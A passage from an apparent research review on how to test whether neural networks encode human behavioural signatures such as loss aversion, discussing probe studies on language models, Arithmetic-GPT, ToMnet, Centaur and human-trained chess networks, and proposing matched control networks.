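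The researchers could measure both effects in ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes the theory predicted, while 12% showed the opposite of both. This agreement was no better than chance, since 25% would have matched the theory if each change had gone up or down at random. The estimates were precise, so the models did respond to context in definite ways. No people made the same purchases, so the study compares the models only with a theory of human choice.

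### How a probe could miss a network that models people

Suppose a researcher applies the earlier regression for the loss-aversion coefficient λ to a text about Mara. If the network expects people to maximise expected value, the regression gives a λ of about 1 for both Mara and a trading program. The same network could still infer Mara's tastes from her shopping almost exactly as a person would, so the researcher could be wrong to conclude from λ alone that the network has no model of humans.

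The gambles may partly explain this. Two machines with stated probabilities look like an arithmetic exercise, and a network trained on many such exercises will calculate. A story about selling a bicycle, with no probabilities and no stated goal, is less likely to prompt calculation. The story should also not mention the bias, because Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models may copy a bias even from a text that calls it one.

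It also helps to compare choosers instead of looking for a particular value of λ. Any consistent difference between the readings for Mara and the program shows that the network treats them as different kinds of agent, even if its estimate of human loss aversion is too low. The difference might reflect only an association between computers and accurate arithmetic, so the monkey and other choosers belong in the comparison too.

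Finally, only some signatures are familiar to everyone. People have always expected each other to feel guilt and take offence, but psychologists began to document many departures from rational choice only in the 1970s. A network that has absorbed ordinary ideas about people is probably more likely to attribute guilt than loss aversion to Mara, so a null result for loss aversion alone is weak evidence.

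### Probes for what a character believes

Researchers have had some success separating a character's point of view from the facts. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk," which is true in both versions but which Noor believes only if she saw the swap.

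The researchers trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, one set to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it. The truth probes worked on many heads, while the belief probes failed on most heads but reached over 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. This is a good design because neither the word "almond" nor whether Noor saw the swap predicts her belief by itself, so the probe needs both. The truth label depends only on which milk the statement names, which may be why it can be predicted from so many more heads.

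Steering showed that this information affects the model's answers. Mistral-7B answered only 33% of questions correctly when the character's belief was false. Steering towards "the character believes it, but it isn't true" raised this to 66%, though accuracy fell from 95% to 85% when the character knew the truth. Steering in a random direction had no such effect. Steering along the direction for the character's belief alone didn't help either, so the improvement seems to depend on the contrast between the two points of view.

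*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that later researchers found similar representations in models that process video. But probes for other people's beliefs are fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up work in which the representation of the facts stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed, while the representation of a character's belief shifted even after changes that should not have mattered.

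A rational agent that missed the swap would also be wrong about the milk, so a false belief is not a human signature. The probe for the "self" in the title detects what is true in the story, so that "self" is not quite the model's own. The method is still useful, because a researcher could write gambles on which Mara and the model itself would choose differently, and train separate probes for the two choices on the same texts.

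### Preferences that change with the role

Language models can also choose in character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked whether each character has its own representation of what it prefers. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and converted the choices into a score for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

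Next, they told Gemma to play characters such as a slacker, a mathematician and a sadist named Damien Kross. The sadist's preferences had a slight negative correlation with those of the ordinary assistant (r = −0.15). The assistant's probe still predicted the sadist's preferences with a positive correlation (r = 0.24), whereas a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have had a correlation of about −0.15. Steering along the assistant's direction also controlled the characters' choices, on average moving the probability of picking a given task from about 5% to about 95%.

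Gemma therefore seems to represent "good" partly from the point of view of whichever character it is playing. Claude's emotion directions are similar, since they don't follow any single character.

The sharing is far from complete. When the researchers applied one character's probe while Gemma was playing another, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the first character's preferences (r = 0.67) than with the second's (r = 0.43). The weights of different characters' probes were also dissimilar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09, although the researchers warn that probes with dissimilar weights can still pick up the same information.

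Transfer almost vanished when the character came from further training rather than a prompt. Between the ordinary Qwen and a version trained to be a sadist, the correlations were −0.10 and 0.05 in the two directions. Transfer was better in a smaller Llama model with trained characters, so model size or design may matter. Steering did not work on Qwen at all.

A loss-aversion probe could have the same problem. If the researcher trains it while the model answers as an assistant, the probe's reading during role-play may mix the assistant's attitude to losses with the character's. Training on several characters should help. With the total fixed at 2,000 tasks, using four characters instead of one raised the average correlation on other characters from 0.49 to 0.71.

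These experiments don't show what happens when a model predicts someone it isn't playing. In a story about Mara, a direction for "good from the speaker's point of view" might track Mara's point of view, the narrator's or neither. The four-chooser design could test this, with an extra version in which the model plays Mara.

### Why choices alone can't label a bias

A probe needs labels, and a label such as "biased" assumes more than a record of choices can support. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour π:

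p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose Mara refuses a bet. Two accounts of her are

She picks the best option. Refusing is worth 1 and playing is worth 0.

She picks the worst option. Refusing is worth −1 and playing is worth 0.

Both accounts predict that she refuses, although they differ completely on what is good for her. A third account says that she values nothing and refuses out of habit. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because every choice she makes can be explained in these same ways. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, but the ambiguity remains.

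The second account is about as simple as the first, because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols. An observer therefore can't reliably rule it out by choosing the simplest account. An account in which people always do exactly what they want and have no biases is also among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is longer, because it has to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They prove the results about simple accounts for any reasonable programming language, but leave the claim about realistic accounts as a conjecture.

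Loss aversion is a less absurd example of the same ambiguity. If Mara's λ is 2, she refuses the coin flip to lose $10 or win $15. She may be exaggerating how much the loss would hurt, in which case she would be better off playing. Or losing $10 may really hurt her twice as much as winning $10 pleases her, in which case she is right to refuse. Both explanations predict the same choice for every possible bet, so no set of gambles can distinguish a bias from a preference.

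Labels should therefore describe the pattern, such as "refuses this bet" or "λ = 2", without calling it an error. Simulating bettors doesn't settle whether the pattern is an error, because a researcher who programs a bettor with λ = 2 can regard that value as either a bias or a taste. A rational agent that can value anything can reproduce any behaviour, so loss aversion departs from the rational-agent baseline only if the researcher first decides that the agent cares about its final wealth rather than about gains and losses.

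A network trained only on choices would have no reason to represent Mara's refusal as a bias rather than a preference. A language model has more evidence, because people also write about what they do, explaining, regretting and criticising it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, but only because they share assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A network could learn those assumptions from writing, although they vary between cultures.

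A researcher could test for this with two texts in which Mara refuses the same bet and works out the odds that evening. In the first, she decides she was silly to refuse, and in the second, she is still glad she refused. Most readers would call the refusal a mistake only in the first text. The set also needs texts in which her only reason for regretting the refusal is that the coin would have landed in her favour, or the probe may learn to detect regret.

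## Networks trained with and without human data

Suppose a probe finds a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 1.4 in a network of unknown origin. This value is within the range of published averages for people, but it supports the conclusion that the network learned from human behaviour only if networks trained without human data rarely produce it. Finding out requires testing such networks, and researchers have already found a λ of 1.4 in one trained only on sums.

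Researchers need some reference networks whose training data includes human behaviour and others whose training data doesn't. Ideally, the two kinds would differ in no other way, but this is hard to arrange.

### A network trained on sums

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, wanted to know why language models sometimes gamble as people do. They suspected that a network might acquire human-like distortions just by learning the arithmetic of expected values. They trained a small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, from scratch on one million computer-generated equations such as

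0.5 × 100 = +50

30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93

The model had 10 million parameters. Its vocabulary of 320 tokens consisted mainly of the whole numbers from 0 to 300 and the arithmetic signs, and included no words for winning, waiting or people.

The researchers then froze the model and wrote gambles from a large human experiment as sums. For each pair of gambles, they recorded the final-layer activations for each gamble's value and for the difference between the two values. A regression on these activations predicted how many people had chosen each gamble.

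| Basis of the prediction | Variance explained, all data | Variance explained, held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic number frequencies | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform number frequencies | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic frequencies but corrupted answers | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Untrained copy of Arithmetic-GPT | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, gambles described in words | 66.2% | 54.0% |
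| Prospect theory | 51.5% | Not reported |
| Network trained directly on the human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |

(The untrained copy scores higher on held-out data because the two columns use different regressions and measures of fit.)

The comparison with prospect theory is less impressive than it looks because the regression could fit 960 weights to the human choices, 320 for each set of activations, while prospect theory has a handful of parameters. The untrained copy is a fairer comparison because it had the same number of weights, and Arithmetic-GPT clearly beat it on held-out data.

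This procedure would fail as a test of whether a network was trained on human data. On held-out gambles, Arithmetic-GPT scored higher than Llama 3, which was trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The regression learned the human pattern from its labels, and the activations only had to provide inputs such as probabilities, payoffs and their products. Any probe that uses human choices as labels has this problem.

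### Why its curves are a false positive

A second analysis used no human choices at all. Zhu and colleagues took the activations for numbers from −300 to +300 and arranged them along a line, keeping the distances between them as close as possible to the original ones. The positions followed the value curve of prospect theory, with exponents of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses and a λ of 1.4. According to this formula, −100 is farther from zero than +100 by a factor of

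1.4 × 100^0.45 / 100^0.42 ≈ 1.6

They did the same for the discount factors 0.99⁰ to 0.99³⁰, which correspond to delays of up to 30 days, discounted at about 1% a day. The best-fitting hyperbola had a discount rate k of 0.08 per day.

Nobody in the network's training data gains, loses or waits for anything, and the network never makes a choice. The distances show which numbers the network represents as similar, and it is the researcher who interprets a negative number as a loss. The curves are therefore false positives for loss aversion and human discounting, even if they describe the activations correctly. Someone who knew only these two figures might well have concluded that the network had learned from people.

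The value of k is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers rescaled the positions to run from 0 to 1. An exponential discounter with a rate of 1% a day values a reward delayed by 30 days at 74% of its immediate value. If that curve is rescaled to fall from 1 to 0 over the 30 days, the best-fitting plain hyperbola has a k of about 0.09. A network that represented the discount factors perfectly could therefore have a fitted k close to Arithmetic-GPT's.

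### Traces of human life in the numbers

These curves are arguably not false positives. The version of Arithmetic-GPT that produced them was not trained on human choices, but the frequencies of the numbers in its training data reflected how people talk and spend. The probabilities followed the distribution of English phrases for likelihood, so values near 1% were about ten times as common as values near 50%. The amounts followed payments out of UK bank accounts, so numbers near 10 were about nine times as common as numbers near 100. When the researchers used uniform frequencies instead, the curves were less human-like.

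This reply explains the bend in the value curve better than the loss aversion. The researchers drew every amount from the same distribution, whether the equation added or subtracted, so the bank data contained no information about losses weighing more than gains. The asymmetry may come from the arithmetic. If the equations add and subtract equally often, for example, about three-quarters of the answers are positive. But this imbalance can't be the whole explanation, since the uniform version had it too.

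The frequencies also contributed little to predicting people's choices between gambles. On held-out data, Arithmetic-GPT explained 24.6 percentage points more of the variance than its untrained copy, and the version with uniform frequencies explained 23.3 points more. Skewed frequencies aren't unique to human life either. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so a network trained on geological data might develop a similarly bent number line.

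Whether a network was trained without human data is a matter of degree. A researcher should vary the frequencies of numbers separately from the choices to see which of them a probe responds to. Arithmetic-GPT can't process a story, so it is a control only for probes used on numerical inputs.

### A network that has only met artificial agents

Unlike Arithmetic-GPT, which has no model of agents, ToMnet (short for "theory of mind network") can show what a probe would find in a network that predicts agents but was trained without human data. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained it to predict what artificial agents would do next as they moved around small grids containing walls and coloured objects. One part of the network summarises an agent's past episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction.

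Some of the agents planned perfectly, and after a single episode of such an agent's behavior, ToMnet could infer which object it preferred. When the researchers penalized some agents heavily for moving, ToMnet also learned to account for effort. If an agent had walked a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take the nearest one next time.

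Other agents were neural networks that had learned by trial and error and could see only part of the grid. Objects sometimes swapped places when an agent reached an intermediate goal. If the swap happened out of sight, the agent at first headed for where it had last seen its favourite object, as ToMnet predicted. ToMnet made much the same predictions even when it had been trained without swaps.

Probes for goals, preferences, effort or false beliefs would presumably fire on ToMnet, so none of these is a human signature. The perfect planners it learns to predict are close to the rational-agent baseline. If a probe for human loss aversion fired on a ToMnet trained only on these planners, the probe would be responding to agent modelling in general or to something unrelated.

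A similar network could also be trained on agents with known quirks. In one of the early experiments, a ToMnet trained on agents with nearly fixed habits predicted that new agents would also have nearly fixed habits, which made its predictions about erratic agents worse. A ToMnet trained on artificial hyperbolic discounters would probably learn to predict hyperbolic discounting in new agents too. Researchers therefore need to know which agents a reference network was trained on, even if none of them were human.

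### Centaur and its base model

A network tuned on human choices can serve as a positive control. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built one, Centaur, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights, equal to 0.15% of the total, to predict the participants' responses.

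Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64% to the responses of participants it had not seen, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. These figures are geometric averages, converted from the reported log-likelihoods. Centaur also did better than Llama in experiments with new cover stories and in logical reasoning, which Psych-101 does not cover.

Tuning also changed the activations. Centaur's activations predicted brain scans of 94 people performing a learning task better than Llama's did. For people reading sentences, the improvement was barely detectable. These results suggest that training on behaviour can make a network's activations more informative about people, but the scans don't show which human signatures, if any, became stronger.

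In another test, Centaur simulated participants who had to predict what other players would do in economic games. It predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial players with matched statistics 35% of the time, and people had shown a similar difference. A probe for human signatures needs this kind of contrast, but the test compared Centaur with people rather than with Llama, so it doesn't show that tuning caused the difference.

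Llama's training data already included a great deal of text about people before it was fine-tuned on human choices to make Centaur. If a probe gives a stronger reading in Centaur than in Llama, it is probably responding to that additional training. Comparing the two models doesn't show how often the probe would fire on networks trained without human data.

### Criticisms of Centaur and its smaller successors

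*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and that the same method could fit data from any domain, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that predicting people's choices is not evidence of human-like cognition. These objections count more against Centaur as a theory of the mind than against its use as a positive control, which only has to represent how people behave. The first objection also suggests a useful comparison with Llama tuned on the same experiments, but with simulated responses in place of the human ones.

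In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that Centaur may rely on patterns in a participant's earlier responses instead of the task. For example, someone who has pressed the left key five times may well press it again, whatever the experiment is about. This criticism would matter more than the previous one, because a network that had learned only such habits would be a poor positive control for loss aversion.

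*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this on smaller successors to Centaur. The researchers removed parts of the text from 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of it. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than random guessing. They did worse still when given only the earlier responses.

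So these models do use the content of the experiments. But their training included no text this vague, and some of the collapse may come from its unfamiliarity. A researcher would have to train a model on earlier responses alone to find out how much they can predict.

A second test supports Oh and Gobet's interpretation. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the earlier judgements carried no information. Shuffling that order hardly affected the tuned models' predictions. In an experiment on delayed payments, each offer depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did affect the predictions.

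Their 14 models had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. With enough additional weights for tuning, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. Positive controls therefore take little computing, since each model trained in 3 to 49 hours on a single processor. But on 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the 14 tuned models beat the best untuned one, so a small model may be a good control for gambles but a poor one for a kind of experiment absent from its training data.

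Ordinary chatbots make worse positive controls than the base models they come from. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a larger collection with about 208,000 participants. Training models to follow instructions, reason or process images made them worse at predicting people. The average effects were small (0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations), but the gap for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. By contrast, Centaur's tuning improved predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training data.

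### Chess networks trained on human games and on self-play

Chess comes closest to a ready-made comparison, because a network can learn it from people's games or from its own. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned only by playing itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), trained linear probes to find human chess concepts in it at many stages of training. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, gives the example of the "bishop pair" (a player still having both bishops), which probes detected most clearly late in training, in the middle to late layers. Although people named the concept, it is useful to any strong player, so finding it in a network is not evidence that the network learned from human data.

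*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues, introduced Maia, a network that kept much of AlphaZero's design but changed the training data to human games. Different versions were trained on games at different skill levels. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the version trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. That equalled the best result at any level from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, or Leela, an open-source successor to AlphaZero.

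Maia-2, the successor to Maia, takes the player's rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate a novice or an expert. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating but plays the best move when given a high one. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and barely changed with the rating.

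They then retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into moves. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained this layer only on activations from the highest rating. Maia-2 therefore keeps the information it needs for the better move even while it imitates a novice's mistake. A probe for the threat would give the same reading for novices and experts, so a probe for human error would have to detect the expected mistake. Many of the 172 concepts are simple facts about the board, so running the same probes on an untrained copy would be a useful check.

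In an experiment on the newer Maia-3, Litman disabled each attention head in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the average depth of the heads that affected a knight fork, a move that attacks the king and queen at once, increased by 0.88 layers. Depth also increased for other kinds of move, even blunders. A probe fixed at one layer might therefore seem to find a difference in knowledge when the relevant computation had only moved to another layer.

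In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one architecture for both Maia-3, which learned from human games, and Leela-CF, which learned from games that Leela had played against itself. But Maia-3 has 79 million parameters and takes the players' ratings as inputs, while Leela-CF has 191 million and learned to reproduce the results of a search through possible moves. Even with these differences, the two are much more alike than a language model and Arithmetic-GPT are. Nobody appears to have run the same probes on both.

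A comparison of Maia-3 and Leela-CF could start with how often people blunder in a position. Although Leela-CF was trained without human data, it may represent how difficult a position is, which would predict many human mistakes. The test set should therefore contain positions that are equally hard for an engine but have different rates of human error. A probe that separates these positions in Maia-3 but not in Leela-CF would have detected something specific to human play.

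Another possible signature is the influence of earlier moves. The best move depends almost entirely on the current position, but Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicts people's moves substantially better when it also receives the previous seven positions, presumably because people stick to their plans. A researcher could give both networks the same position with different histories and check whether the activations that determine the next move change more in Maia-3. The comparison should also include artificial players with plans and limited memory, since they might show the same effect.

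### A matched comparison

A researcher could build a stricter version of this comparison for choices about money. They would rewrite gambles and delayed payments from Psych-101 in a fixed template with a small vocabulary, then train small networks with the same architecture on versions of this text that differ only in the responses.

| Source of the responses | What a positive reading would mean |
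|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | The probe texts alone can produce the reading |
| Random choices | Learning the numbers and the template is enough |
| Noisy rational agents | Learning to predict rational agents is enough |
| Artificial foragers, and bettors who can go broke | Non-human pressures can produce the same pattern |
| People | The probe can detect the signature when human data are present |

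The rational agents should be about as noisy as people, or the probe may detect the difference in noise. To deal with the problem that Arithmetic-GPT raised, the researcher should also train some networks on simulated responses to problems with uniformly distributed numbers and others on responses to problems with realistic ones. This isn't possible with the human responses, because people answered only the problems they saw.

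The template could also include a label for the chooser. One version would label human responses "person" and simulated ones "program", and another would swap the labels. If the probe detects learned human behaviour, its reading should track the human responses under either label. A reading that tracks the word "person" instead would be due to something else about the word.

The researcher would fit a new probe to each network, using the same probe texts and training procedure for all of them. The labels should not come from human choices. For loss aversion, the researcher could reuse the earlier regression for λ, trained on simulated bettors. A positive reading would be a λ for "person" that exceeds the λ for "program" by a margin fixed in advance. The researcher should choose the layer and the margin using one group of networks and measure the error rates on another.

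If the probe fired on none of 59 independent networks trained without human responses, the researcher could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate was below 5%. The networks should differ in their simulated agents as well as their random starting weights, because a flaw in one set of agents would affect every network trained on it. Training this many networks is feasible, since Zhu and colleagues trained Arithmetic-GPT on a single consumer graphics card.

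This design would not work as it stands for guilt, politeness or irony, which need far richer language. People wrote almost all the text that language models learn from, so no large model trained on ordinary language can serve as a reference network without human data. As a partial substitute, researchers could train several copies of a model on the same amount of text, replacing more of the fiction, conversation and psychology with technical writing in each successive copy. If the probe's reading fell steadily across the copies while their grammar remained intact, the signature would probably depend on what the model had read about people.
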